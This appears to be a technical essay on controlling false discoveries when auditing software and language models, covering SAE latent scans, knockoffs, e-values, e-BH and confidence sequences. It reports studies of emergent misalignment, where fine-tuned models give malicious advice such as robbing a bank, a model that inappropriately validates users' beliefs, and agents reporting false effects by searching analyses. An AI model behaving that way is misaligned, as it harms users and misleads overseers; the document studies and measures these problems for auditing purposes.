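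A faulty harness can also miss a real bug, for instance by stopping before it reaches the suspicious code. Sheng and colleagues examined 586 harnesses that open-source projects already used and found 53 defects, 45 of which maintainers confirmed. Repairing them exposed two real bugs, including one that had been in OpenSSL for more than 25 years. A test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone has checked that it reached the suspicious code.

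Reviewers can also check the diagnosis by fixing only the suspected fault and running the test again. If the crash remains, the report has probably misidentified the cause. Reviewers should do all of this on an isolated copy of the software and share the test privately with the maintainers until a fix is available.

### What is left for the reviewer

The curl reports showed that a real bug is not always a vulnerability, so a working test is not enough to confirm one. Developers also told Zhao and colleagues that two of the reported behaviours were intentional, though the developers then revised the documentation. A reviewer still has to compare the test with the project's threat model, look for duplicates and judge the severity.

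The reviewer can work faster if each candidate includes the exact claim, the software version, the test and the result of the independent rerun. Candidates without a proof should include what the agent tried and why it failed, since a real bug is more likely if the attempt failed because of missing hardware than if the program correctly rejected the input.

False reports also affect how maintainers treat later reports. Sheng and colleagues asked 50 open-source projects about working together on AI-generated harnesses and bug reports, and 58% never replied. The main concern among those that did was that earlier automated tools had sent them many convincing reports of crashes that were actually caused by faulty harnesses.

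## Scanning a model's internal units

Researchers who scan a model's latents also work in stages. They first run a test that takes little compute on every latent, then a more compute-intensive test on those that pass. The first test usually measures how strongly a latent correlates with the behaviour they want to explain. The second changes the latent and measures what the model does differently. Many latents pass the first test and fail the second, because a latent can correlate with a behaviour without causing it.

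### How OpenAI traced misbehaviour to ten latents

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied a side effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of bad advice in one area, such as car maintenance. The resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. One told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. To explain it, the team searched an SAE with 2.1 million latents:

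1. They compared each latent's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, which means adding the latent's direction to the model's activations as it writes. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, as judged by an automatic grader.
3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40 and used the highest one that kept incoherence at 10% or below. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect.
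4. They steered the misaligned models away from these latents, which reduced the misalignment.

The strongest latent responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, so the team named it "toxic persona". Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

The increase in activation was only a rough guide to a latent's effect. None of the nine latents that increased most made the final list of ten, and only four of the ten were among the top 100. Just one was in the bottom half of the 1,000, so the cut-off probably excluded few strong latents that had increased. However, it excluded every latent that had decreased. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later applied the same method to those latents and found several, related to helpful assistants, that also affect the behaviour.

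The team used the same 44 questions to rank the latents, steer with them and measure the effects, so the winner's curse may have inflated the reported effects. But the main finding is unlikely to be an accident, because the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were again in the top 100 when the team ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, provide stronger evidence from a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They selected latents on the same 44 questions but evaluated the results on separate ones. They fine-tuned new models on bad advice or vulnerable code, with a penalty whenever the selected latents moved in the direction associated with misalignment. Averaged over six kinds of training data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, while the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.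 With much longer training, the misalignment returned, apparently through other latents or layers. The selected latents therefore affect the behaviour but are not its only possible cause.

### Three claims about a latent

A researcher who links a latent to a behaviour may be claiming that the latent correlates with the behaviour, that it carries information about the behaviour that the other latents lack, or that changing it changes the behaviour.

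Suppose latents A and B always activate together, and the model's answer depends only on B. Both correlate with the answer and carry the same information, but only changing B changes the answer. A latent can also carry information that no other latent has and that the model never uses.

Each claim has its own null hypothesis, and each null needs its own source of comparison:

| Claim | Null hypothesis | What to compare with |
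|---|---|---|
| The latent correlates with the behaviour | Its activations are unrelated to the behaviour | The same latent with shuffled labels |
| It carries information the others lack | Given the other latents, it says nothing more about the behaviour | A synthetic copy of the latent |
| Changing it changes the behaviour | Changing it has no more effect than changing a similar latent | Randomly chosen latents with similar activity |

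A correction procedure limits errors only for the claim tested by the p-values. If every latent on a list were like A, the list could meet a 5% FDR limit for the first claim and still be wrong about the third for every latent.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

Even the first claim can be true for an uninteresting reason. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their standard analysis did not correct for the number of places tested, so it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

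*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. This erased everything the model had learned. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main patterns of variation in each layer correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Several correlations were statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

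This is the easy case because the correlations were weak and, according to the paper, Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction should remove them. Probes, which are simple classifiers that predict sentiment from the activations, are a harder case. On the random network, they did better than chance on new sentences. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn to tell "wonderful" from "awful". Correcting for multiple testing will not remove this result, because the activations really are related to sentiment.

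The paper's remedy is to change the null hypothesis. It applies the same analysis to 100 networks with the same architecture and random weights, which serve as the calibration set for a conformal p-value. The results were:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Layers better than chance | Layers better than random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | BERT | All | None |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | All | Middle layers |
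| Location of a named place | Pythia-160M | All | Final layers |

BERT may still represent sentiment despite the sentiment result. A probe can detect sentiment well from individual words alone, which leaves a trained network little room to do better, and the later layers did show a rising trend. For locations, the random networks kept the trained model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before the first layer. Those embeddings already contained much of the geographic information, so this comparison measured only what the layers after them added.

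A researcher can use other nulls to answer other questions, for example by randomizing a single layer, rotating the activations at random or using a partly trained version of the model. Several of these take very little compute because they need no new training.

The test needs some changes before it can be used to sweep latents. With 100 random networks, no p-value can be below 1/101, so Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% over 32,768 latents can't flag any latents unless it flags at least 3,245. A latent also has no counterpart in a random network, because an SAE trained on that network finds different directions. One solution is to run the entire sweep on each random network, with a newly trained SAE, and compare the number of latents flagged. If the trained network yields 400 and the random ones average 300, training accounts for only about a quarter of the list. A label that makes sense doesn't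 show that a latent comes from training, since earlier work cited in the paper found apparently interpretable latents in random networks too.

### How knockoffs work

Knockoffs test the second claim, that a latent carries information the others lack. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a latent that serves as its decoy. Enkhbayar made knockoffs for the 512 most active latents in the film-review study, using 4,096 labelled sentences. A valid set of knockoffs meets two conditions:

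- If we swap any of the latents with their knockoffs, the joint distribution of all the variables stays the same. A knockoff therefore has the same relationship with the other latents as its original does.
- Given the real latents, the knockoffs are independent of the labels. Making them without looking at the labels ensures this.

If the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution, there is a simple recipe. Let X be the table of activations, with a row for each sentence, a column for each latent and the column averages subtracted. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the latents and S a diagonal matrix. The knockoffs are

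X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + random noise with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S

These knockoffs have the same covariances with one another as the latents have. Each knockoff also has the same covariance with every other latent as its original does, but its covariance with its original is lower than the original's variance by the matching entry of S. Large entries make the test more sensitive, because a knockoff that nearly duplicates its original can replace it in a prediction. Enkhbayar used one value for all the entries. That value can't exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is close to zero when some latents nearly duplicate others.

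The next step is a single logistic regression that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The statistic for each latent is

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a latent adds nothing to the others, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W at or below −t then estimates how many useless latents have W at or above t. For an FDR limit of q, the rule selects every latent with W of at least τ, where τ is the smallest t that satisfies

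(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

This is the (D + 1)/T rule from proteomics, with knockoffs as the decoys.

### What the Pythia study found

At a 10% limit, the threshold was 0.158 and the rule selected 129 of the 512 latents. The formula adds 1 to the number of latents with a W of −0.158 or lower, and the total can be at most 10% of 129, or 12.9. At most 11 latents therefore had a W that low. At least five did, because the five most negative values in the study range from −0.297 to −0.445.

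Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The second figure does not follow, because a latent that carries information can still miss the threshold if there is too little data. W was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for 180. If uninformative latents are equally likely to fall on either side, no more than about 180 of the positive ones should be uninformative, which leaves around 150 that carry information. That is more than the total number selected, and about a dozen of those selected should be false findings if the FDR is near its limit.

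The study also describes latents with strongly negative values as misleading. But useless latents get negative values by chance, and the threshold rule relies on this.

The most serious weakness is the assumption that the latents are normally distributed. An SAE latent is exactly zero on many texts. Latent 26371, which has the third-highest W, is active on only about 5% of the sentences, but its knockoff contains random noise, so it is non-zero on practically all of them. The knockoffs match the averages and covariances of the latents but not this sparsity, so swapping a latent with its knockoff changes the joint distribution. W may then no longer be equally likely to be positive or negative for a useless latent, and the true FDR could be higher or lower than 10%.

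Nobody knows which latents carry sentiment information, so the study can't show how well the method worked. Its classifier was right on 77.4% of the sentences, but it had been trained on those same sentences. A better check would be to generate artificial labels from, say, 20 chosen latents, run the method and count how many latents it selects outside those 20. Repeating the analysis with new random noise would show how much the list of selected latents depends on one draw of the knockoffs.

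Keeping only the most active latents does not bias the test, because that step ignores the labels. But the study left out 98% of the latents, including rarely active ones that might respond very specifically to sentiment. The result therefore shows only that a selected latent carries information the other 511 tested latents lack. One of the 32,256 untested latents might carry the same information. The method needs more sentences than latents, so testing every latent would take far more than 4,096 sentences.

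Enkhbayar also reports a 5.4-fold separation between the selected and rejected latents, which is the average W of the selected latents (0.363) divided by the average size of W among the rest (0.067). Some of this gap is automatic, because the method selects latents for having a high W. Splitting off the top quarter of 512 random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero would give a ratio of about 2. Noise alone therefore nearly reaches the 2 to 3 that the study describes as the usual threshold for a meaningful separation. A ratio of 5.4 is well above the level expected from noise, so the list probably contains real signal, but the ratio is little help in estimating how many of its entries are false.

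### Selected latents that do little when changed

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether latents that pass a statistical screen also affect the model. They used four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They scored how important each latent was for predicting the model's confidence in the right answer on 7,063 prompts, and selected latents within each task using Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%. They then changed latents on 1,755 other prompts and measured the effects.

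In 208 (28%) of the 756 pairs of a selected latent and a task that could be analysed, switching the latent off had a negligible predicted effect, less than a thousandth of a standard deviation in the log-probability of the right answer. This does not necessarily mean that Benjamini-Hochberg failed, because it controlled errors about a different claim than whether switching a latent off has an effect.

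In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Switching off the top-ranked of the 39 latents selected for this task raised this to 35.3%. Switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 40.3%, even though doing so changed the activations much less. Guo and colleagues chose the example afterwards as an illustration, so it does not show how often a lower-ranked latent has a larger effect than a higher-ranked one.

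The predicted effects come from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every activation at once. Multiplying it by the planned change to a latent predicts the effect. Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with the actual effects of switching off one latent at a time, and did the same for predictions from a probe:

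| Model | Gradient gives the right sign | Probe gives the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's results look worse than guessing because it reads only the last position in the prompt. When a latent is active only earlier, the probe predicts no change, and the comparison counts that as a wrong sign. In the 331 latent-task pairs where the probe and the gradient both predicted a noticeable effect, they agreed on its direction in 217, or 66%, which is a fairer measure of the probe but still a poor result. Probes that read an average over all positions rarely missed a latent's activity, but they disagreed with the gradient about the sign in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average.

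Gradients predict the effects of small changes, but a large change can push the model into a range where it responds differently. When Guo and colleagues steered by five times a latent's highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most latents. A researcher who plans a large change therefore has to make it and measure the result.

Gradients also helped to choose latents. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the importance test in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for the average advantage included zero. A good observational screen can therefore find influential latents, but it can't establish what they do.

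In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used gradients to improve OpenAI's audit method. They took a model with emergent misalignment and collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. They then estimated how much each latent contributed to the bad answer compared with the good one. The top 100 latents by this measure included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by difference in activation. The same was true for a model that validated users' beliefs inappropriately. The new ranking also needs only one model, whereas the original audit needed versions from before and after fine-tuning.

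### Why observation cannot settle the effect

Ordinary text produces only certain combinations of activations. If latents A and B always activate together, we can't learn from text how the model responds when A is active and B is not, yet steering with A creates exactly that situation. Two networks could give identical answers to every text and react in opposite ways to the steering. Any statistic calculated only from activations and answers, including correlations, probes and knockoffs, would be the same for both networks, so it can't distinguish them. More text helps only if it produces the missing combinations.

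Guo and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. They also measured how much of the change made by their steering lay outside the combinations they had observed. Within groups of similar prompts, it was typically more than 99.9%. However, the groups were small. The activations from eleven prompts can differ in at most ten independent directions, while activations in these models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Larger groups would cover more of these directions.

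Someone with access to a model's weights can change the latent, whereas a geneticist often has to draw conclusions from observation because changing a person's genes is rarely an option.

### What to compare an intervention with

Changing almost any latent strongly enough will alter a model's answers, so an effect means little without a comparison. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) identified 26 latents associated with Llama-3.3-70B sometimes correcting itself while being steered. Switching them off lowered the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. For comparison, the researchers used the same prompts and random seeds but switched off three random sets of 26 latents that were active about as often and as strongly. The rate rose slightly, from 3.8% to 4.2%.

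This makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation. But with only three random sets, ranking the chosen set among them can't give a p-value below 1/4. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 random sets.

A latent can have a larger effect than random changes without acting through the concept in its label. *SteerCheck* (2026) makes this point about steering vectors, which researchers usually compare with random directions of the same length. A vector might outperform those directions because it disrupts the model more or makes it oppose the user. For example, a vector meant to make a model more truthful could reduce flattery by making the model contradict people. Questions on which the user is right would expose this, because a truthful model should agree. *SteerCheck* recommends matching directions by their effect on how the model functions instead of by length. Its main evidence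 concerns a single behaviour, so the size of the problem for other behaviours is unknown.

### A procedure for a sweep of latents

1. Choose the claim. A latent that serves as a warning light only has to correlate with the behaviour on new text. A latent that someone will change to prevent the behaviour has to affect it. The claim about unique information matters when the aim is a short list without redundant entries.
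2. Choose the null hypothesis that matches the claim. For a correlation, use shuffled labels, and add randomized networks if the claim is that the model learned the concept in training. For unique information, use knockoffs. For an effect, use random latents with similar activity.
3. Split the prompts before looking at any results. Guo and colleagues used 80% for selection and 20% for evaluation, and removed ten evaluation prompts that also occurred in the selection set. Prompts written from the same template should go on the same side, since they are nearly duplicates.
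4. Screen all the latents on the first part. If the claim is about effects, rank them by gradient and include those that suppress the behaviour as well as those that promote it. Group latents that nearly duplicate one another. Fix the list of candidates, the strength of the change and the limit on incoherent answers.
5. Intervene on the second part. Where both kinds of model exist, steer the well-behaved one towards the behaviour and the misbehaving one away from it, as *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) does with three open models. Do the same with the random latents, and rank each candidate's effect among theirs to get a p-value.
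6. Apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the candidates tested in step 5. The latents rejected in step 4 don't count, because the second part of the data played no role in rejecting them.
7. Report how many latents entered and passed each stage, and take the size of each effect from the second part only.

The more candidates the team tests, the more random latents it needs. With 40 candidates and a 10% FDR limit, reporting ten latents requires each to have a p-value of at most 0.025. Thirty-nine random latents are just enough for this, provided each of the ten has a larger effect than all 39. Reporting a single latent would require 399 random latents. If the team skipped the screening on separate data and steered with 1,000 candidates, it would need 999 random latents to report even ten. These p-values assume that the team fixed its list of candidates in advance. A researcher or agent that chooses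 each intervention after seeing the last result needs other tools, such as confidence sequences.

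## Controlling errors when an agent chooses the next test

An AI agent investigating a codebase or a model usually tries a prompt, a file or a latent, uses the result to choose the next test, and stops when it finds something. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the amount of data and the analysis were fixed beforehand. Suppose an agent tests for a behaviour that the target model does not have. It collects replies in up to ten equal batches, computes a p-value for all the replies so far after each batch, and stops as soon as that value is 0.05 or lower. It will report a false effect in about 19% of such tests instead of 5%, and with no limit on the number of batches it would eventually report one every time. An agent can also produce false positives from a fixed set of data by trying several analyses and reporting the best.

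### Eleven models search data with no effect

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured how much this kind of search matters. They randomly assigned units in real databases, such as products or racing drivers, to a "treatment" that had no effect. A language model then had ten rounds to analyse each experiment. After seeing the estimate and p-value from one round, it could change which facts about a unit's history the next round adjusted for. At the end it had to tell a product team whether the effect was significant. Eleven models analysed 240 experiments each.

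When the models worked on the full data and chose which analysis to report, they found a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model. The rate should have been 5%. Ten independent tests would have produced at least one significant result in 40% of experiments, but the increase was smaller because ten analyses of the same data tend to agree.

The paper's remedy, Lock Before Reveal, splits the data into ten batches. The model locks its analysis before it sees a batch's outcomes, and the system permanently records the result. The model can use that batch to improve its analysis of the next one only after the result is recorded. The procedure lowered the false positive rate to between 5.4% and 7.9%. When the researchers reran the same locked analyses on the full data and reported the most significant one, the rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The protection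 therefore comes from the order of these steps rather than from better analyses.

The locked rate averaged 6.8%, still above 5%. Search does not explain the excess, because the models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, had a rate of 7.5%. In a larger check with 2,000 fresh random assignments, the locked method's 95% intervals missed the true effect about 5% of the time, so the excess may be due to chance or to the four databases in the main experiment.

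A common alternative to locking is to search on part of the data and test on the rest. Locking uses every batch for both, and its confidence intervals were 17% to 19% narrower than those of a search that set aside three of the ten batches. Someone studying latents can apply locking to new batches of text.

### Evidence as a bet

Locking protects the choice of analysis, but the agent must still decide in advance when to stop. E-values remove that restriction. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis holds. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains it as the money a bettor has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor cannot expect to profit, whatever bets they choose.

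Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model refuses at most 20% of a certain kind of request, and an agent bets that the rate is closer to 50%. After each reply, the agent multiplies its money by the probability of that reply at a 50% rate divided by the probability at a 20% rate. A refusal multiplies the money by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and an answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the true rate is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is lower, the agent loses money on average.

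Seven replies might give these results:

| Reply | Result | E-value so far | P-value if the agent had planned to stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Answer | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 | Refusal | 3.9 | 0.10 |
| 4 | Refusal | 9.8 | 0.027 |
| 5 | Answer | 6.1 | 0.058 |
| 6 | Refusal | 15.3 | 0.017 |
| 7 | Refusal | 38.1 | 0.005 |

An agent that stopped once the p-value fell below 0.05 would have stopped at the fourth reply, even though the fifth raised the p-value above 0.05 again. If the agent instead stops when the e-value reaches 20, which happens here at the seventh reply, its chance of a false positive is at most 5%. This follows from Ville's inequality: if the null hypothesis holds, the probability that the e-value ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

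The inequality holds because nobody can make a fair game profitable by choosing when to quit. Suppose the agent stops as soon as it has $20. If it reached $20 more than one time in 20, its average final wealth would exceed the $1 it started with, and the fair game would be profitable. The argument depends on wealth never falling below zero, because a gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and always come out ahead. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that the agent can use any stopping rule because it cannot go into debt.

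This freedom makes the test less powerful. After seven replies, the e-value of 38.1 corresponds to a p-value of at most 1/38.1, or 0.026, while a test planned for exactly seven replies gives 0.005. An agent that can commit to a sample size needs less data if it uses the ordinary test.

E-values are also easy to combine. Wang and Ramdas (2020) note in *False discovery rate control with e-values* that averaging them always gives a valid e-value. Multiplying them does too if, under the null hypothesis, each new e-value has an expected value of at most 1 regardless of the earlier ones. Fresh replies from a model that keeps no memory of earlier queries meet this condition. Repeated scans of one file may not, because the scanner can make the same mistake every time.

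### The e-BH procedure

An agent that tests many hypotheses still needs a correction for multiple testing. Wang and Ramdas adapted Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values. For m hypotheses and an FDR limit of α, their e-BH procedure works as follows:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least m/(αk).
3. Report the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, or none if no rank qualifies.

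With ten hypotheses and a 10% limit, the thresholds are 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and so on. If the four largest e-values are 140, 62, 38.1 and 9, the procedure reports three hypotheses. If the refusal example's 38.1 were the only strong result, the procedure would not report it, because it is below 100.

The procedure keeps the FDR at or below α however the e-values depend on one another. On a list of length k, every e-value is at least m/(αk). Multiplying a false finding's e-value by α/m therefore gives at least 1/k, which is that finding's share of the list. The total false share is thus at most α/m times the sum of the e-values of all the true null hypotheses. There are at most m of these e-values, each with an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most α. This bound doesn't depend on k, and the proof assumes nothing about how the e-values are related.

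The e-BH procedure suits an agent whose hypotheses overlap and whose choice of the next test depends on everything it has seen. The drawback is lower power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the procedure's actual FDR is often far below the limit, so it misses findings it could have reported.

E-BH is a poor choice for a single pass that already has valid p-values. To report 40 of the kernel's 35,000 files at a 10% limit, Benjamini-Hochberg needs p-values of at most 1/8,750, while e-BH needs e-values of at least 8,750. However, 1/p is not a valid e-value because its expected value is infinite. The conversion 1/(2√p) is valid, but it turns a p-value of 1/8,750 into an e-value of only 47.

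### An agent that searches for a model's behaviours

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas at Google DeepMind in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. A discovery agent sends queries to a target model and reports patterns in its behaviour. They confirmed, for example, that an image model draws orange cats more often when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one, a difference in frequency that a single picture could not show.

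The agents worked on five tasks, with between 400 and 900 queries for each. On text, they looked for dishes whose recipes are longer in French than in English, and for topics on which a model avoids hedging words. On images, they looked for biases in cats' colours, biases in which hand people use, and patterns that a model can or cannot mirror correctly.

Madras and colleagues compared five ways of prompting an agent to search:

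- **Self-report** asks the target to describe its own behaviour.
- **Uniform probing** spreads the queries evenly over a fixed list of categories.
- **Repeated-sample probing** covers fewer categories but samples each prompt several times.
- **Adaptive red teaming** writes small batches of unusual prompts, each based on the replies to the last.
- **The investigator agent** keeps a log of every query and reply, and uses it to choose queries and write the final list.

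None of these includes a statistical test. To add one, the researchers used half of the budget for the search and the other half for fresh queries about each reported behaviour. They converted the resulting p-values to e-values and applied e-BH with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate.

Three of the tested methods gather evidence during the search. In each round, the agent picks a new or existing hypothesis, sends a batch of fresh queries, and multiplies the hypothesis's e-value by the new result. The simplest method, type-I error control, reports a hypothesis once its e-value reaches 10. BUW-EBH and DISCO apply e-BH at the end.

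Since nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours, the researchers tested each reported behaviour again on 100 new queries. They counted it as a true discovery if the p-value was at most 0.05, and estimated the FDR from the number of large p-values. In the table, an arrow shows the change when e-BH was added:

| Method | Text: FDR | Text: true discoveries | Images: FDR | Images: true discoveries |
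|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% → 1% | 1.0 → 0.5 | 67% → 19% | 3.6 → 2.4 |
| Uniform probing | 70% → 2% | 1.3 → 0.3 | 67% → 7% | 2.0 → 1.3 |
| Repeated-sample probing | 63% → 2% | 2.2 → 1.5 | 59% → 10% | 2.6 → 1.4 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% → 0% | 3.1 → 2.6 | 51% → 10% | 3.7 → 2.7 |
| Investigator agent | 27% → 2% | 4.0 → 3.0 | 53% → 10% | 3.5 → 2.4 |
| Type-I error control | 1% | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 |
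| BUW-EBH | 1% | 4.4 | 0% | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0% | 7.1 | 1% | 6.9 |

Without a test, a large share of the reported behaviours were false. In one run, self-report produced the claim that an image model often fails to mirror complex patterns, but the model then mirrored 99 of 100 correctly. The false discovery rate also depended heavily on the agent. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had a rate of 83% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the investigator agent did better with Gemini (19%) than with Claude (45%).

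Adding e-BH reduced the five prompting methods' true discoveries by 36% on average. Some of that loss comes from halving the search budget rather than from e-BH's thresholds.

The estimated FDR still exceeded 10% on some image tasks. On the handedness task, it was 29% for self-report and 21% for adaptive red teaming, even with e-BH. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were too vague to test properly. If a claim doesn't specify which prompts it covers, the search and the later check can test different things.

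### Adapting to the number of hypotheses

The e-BH proof treats m as a fixed number, but an agent usually doesn't know in advance how many hypotheses it will test. BUW-EBH uses the largest number that the budget allows. The recipe task had 900 queries in batches of 30, so m was 30, and reporting five behaviours required e-values of at least 60. If the agent had tested only ten hypotheses and could use m = 10, e-values of 20 would have been enough.

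Setting m by counting the hypotheses afterwards is unsafe because an agent might stop proposing new ones as soon as a false one gets a high e-value by chance. That would make m small exactly when the threshold should be high. DISCO avoids this by hiding the target's replies from the part of the agent that picks hypotheses and showing it only a rough grade of the evidence for each one. DISCO also stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches 50 or after three rounds. The FDR guarantee then holds unless some false hypothesis reaches 50, which had a probability of about 3% in a typical run.

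DISCO found about 60% to 70% more true behaviours than BUW-EBH. DISCO's figures average the version just described, which hid the replies from the agent, with a second version that showed the agent exact e-values and details of the replies. On the text tasks, the first version found 8.9 true behaviours and the second found 5.3. Hiding information therefore did not seem to hurt the search, although the second version also had to meet a stricter threshold.

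Type-I error control did about as well, although it doesn't guarantee any limit on the FDR. This was probably because many of the hypotheses the agents proposed were true. In a simulation where real behaviours were rare, the same method exceeded the FDR limit, as expected from the low base rate.

### Watching an estimate as it settles

An e-value measures the evidence against a claim, but a researcher who intervenes on a model's internal units often wants to know how large an effect is. A confidence sequence gives a range for the effect after every observation, and all of these ranges contain the true value with a set probability, such as 95%. The researcher can therefore check the range as data comes in and stop collecting data at any point. An ordinary confidence interval has its stated probability only if the sample size was chosen in advance.

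*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies confidence sequences to such interventions. One experiment tests GPT-2 Small on sentences in which John gives a drink to someone and the correct completion is "Mary". Earlier work identified a set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that seem to produce this answer. The test runs the model on a corrupted prompt, copies in the activations of the chosen heads from a normal run, and measures how much of the normal preference for "Mary" returns, on a scale from 0 to 1.

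The simplest confidence sequence divides the 5% allowance for error among all possible sample sizes. After n tests, the range extends on either side of the average by

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 0.05 × 6/(π²n²)

After 2,000 tests this is 0.070. The same inequality gives 0.030 if the researcher commits to 2,000 tests in advance.

A confidence sequence based on betting is usually much tighter. For each possible value v of the true average, an imaginary bettor starts with $1 and multiplies it after each test by

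1 + λ(score − v)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results. If v is the true average, the game is fair, so this bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The range consists of every v whose bettor has not yet reached $20. When the scores vary little, bettors with wrong values of v get rich quickly. After 2,000 tests on GPT-2 the range extended only about 0.005 on either side.

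All 13 heads together restored 97.2% of the preference on average. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the true figure was at least 90%, while the simple method needed 1,875. Three of the heads alone restored 96.4%, and the betting method needed 110 tests to confirm that they passed 90%.

Asiaee's method also lets the agent concentrate on likely failures without biasing the average. Suppose one type of intervention makes up 10% of the tests that a claim covers, and the agent suspects that this type often fails. The agent can draw 70% of its tests from the original mix and 30% from that type alone, which raises the type's share to 37%. Each result of that type then gets a weight of 0.10/0.37, or 0.27, and every other result gets a weight of 0.90/0.63, or 1.43. The weighted average still estimates the average over the original mix, provided the agent sets the sampling mix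 for each test before seeing its result.

In Asiaee's comparison, adaptive sampling, which uses earlier failures to choose the next test, needed more tests than random sampling. The comparison measured how often a simplified copy of a small digit classifier agreed with the original. Showing that a poor copy agreed less than 70% of the time took a median of 88 tests with random sampling and 118 with adaptive sampling. Showing that a good copy agreed at least 90% of the time took medians of 1,217 and 3,800, respectively. Each median comes from only five runs, and adaptive sampling might do better when failures are rarer.

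Asiaee's simplest option for testing many components is the Bonferroni correction. For 32,768 latents, each bettor would have to reach $655,360 instead of $20. A successful bettor's money grows roughly exponentially, so this takes only about 4.5 times as many tests per latent. With e-BH at a 10% limit, each latent in a list of 400 needs an e-value of at least 819, which takes about 2.2 times as many tests as a single latent at the 5% level. Asiaee has not yet tried e-BH in this setting but calls it the immediate next step. A researcher can also drop weak candidates early and use the saved tests on stronger ones.

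### Findings that arrive with each code change

A team that scans every change to its code has to decide on each candidate before the next one arrives, without knowing how many there will be, so it never has a complete list of results to sort. Online FDR methods set the threshold for each test using only earlier results. Many of them keep an allowance of permitted error, which each test reduces and each discovery partly restores.

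*On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) introduced two such methods, LOND and LORD. LOND starts with a series of numbers β₁, β₂, β₃, … that add up to the FDR limit. If the team has made D discoveries before test t, the threshold for that test is βₜ(D + 1). A false finding at test t makes up at most 1/(D + 1) of the final list and occurs with probability at most βₜ(D + 1), so it adds at most βₜ to the FDR. The FDR over all tests therefore stays within the limit.

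The thresholds can become very strict. With a 10% limit and βₜ proportional to 1/t², the threshold is 0.06 for the first test. By the hundredth, it is 0.000006 if the team has found nothing, or 0.00006 after nine discoveries. LORD recovers better after a long period without discoveries because its thresholds depend on the time since recent ones. A later method, SAFFRON, estimates how many of the null hypotheses are true. According to *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018), SAFFRON can find more real effects than an improved version of LORD when those effects are common and strong. Most code changes are clean, so a team would probably gain little from SAFFRON.

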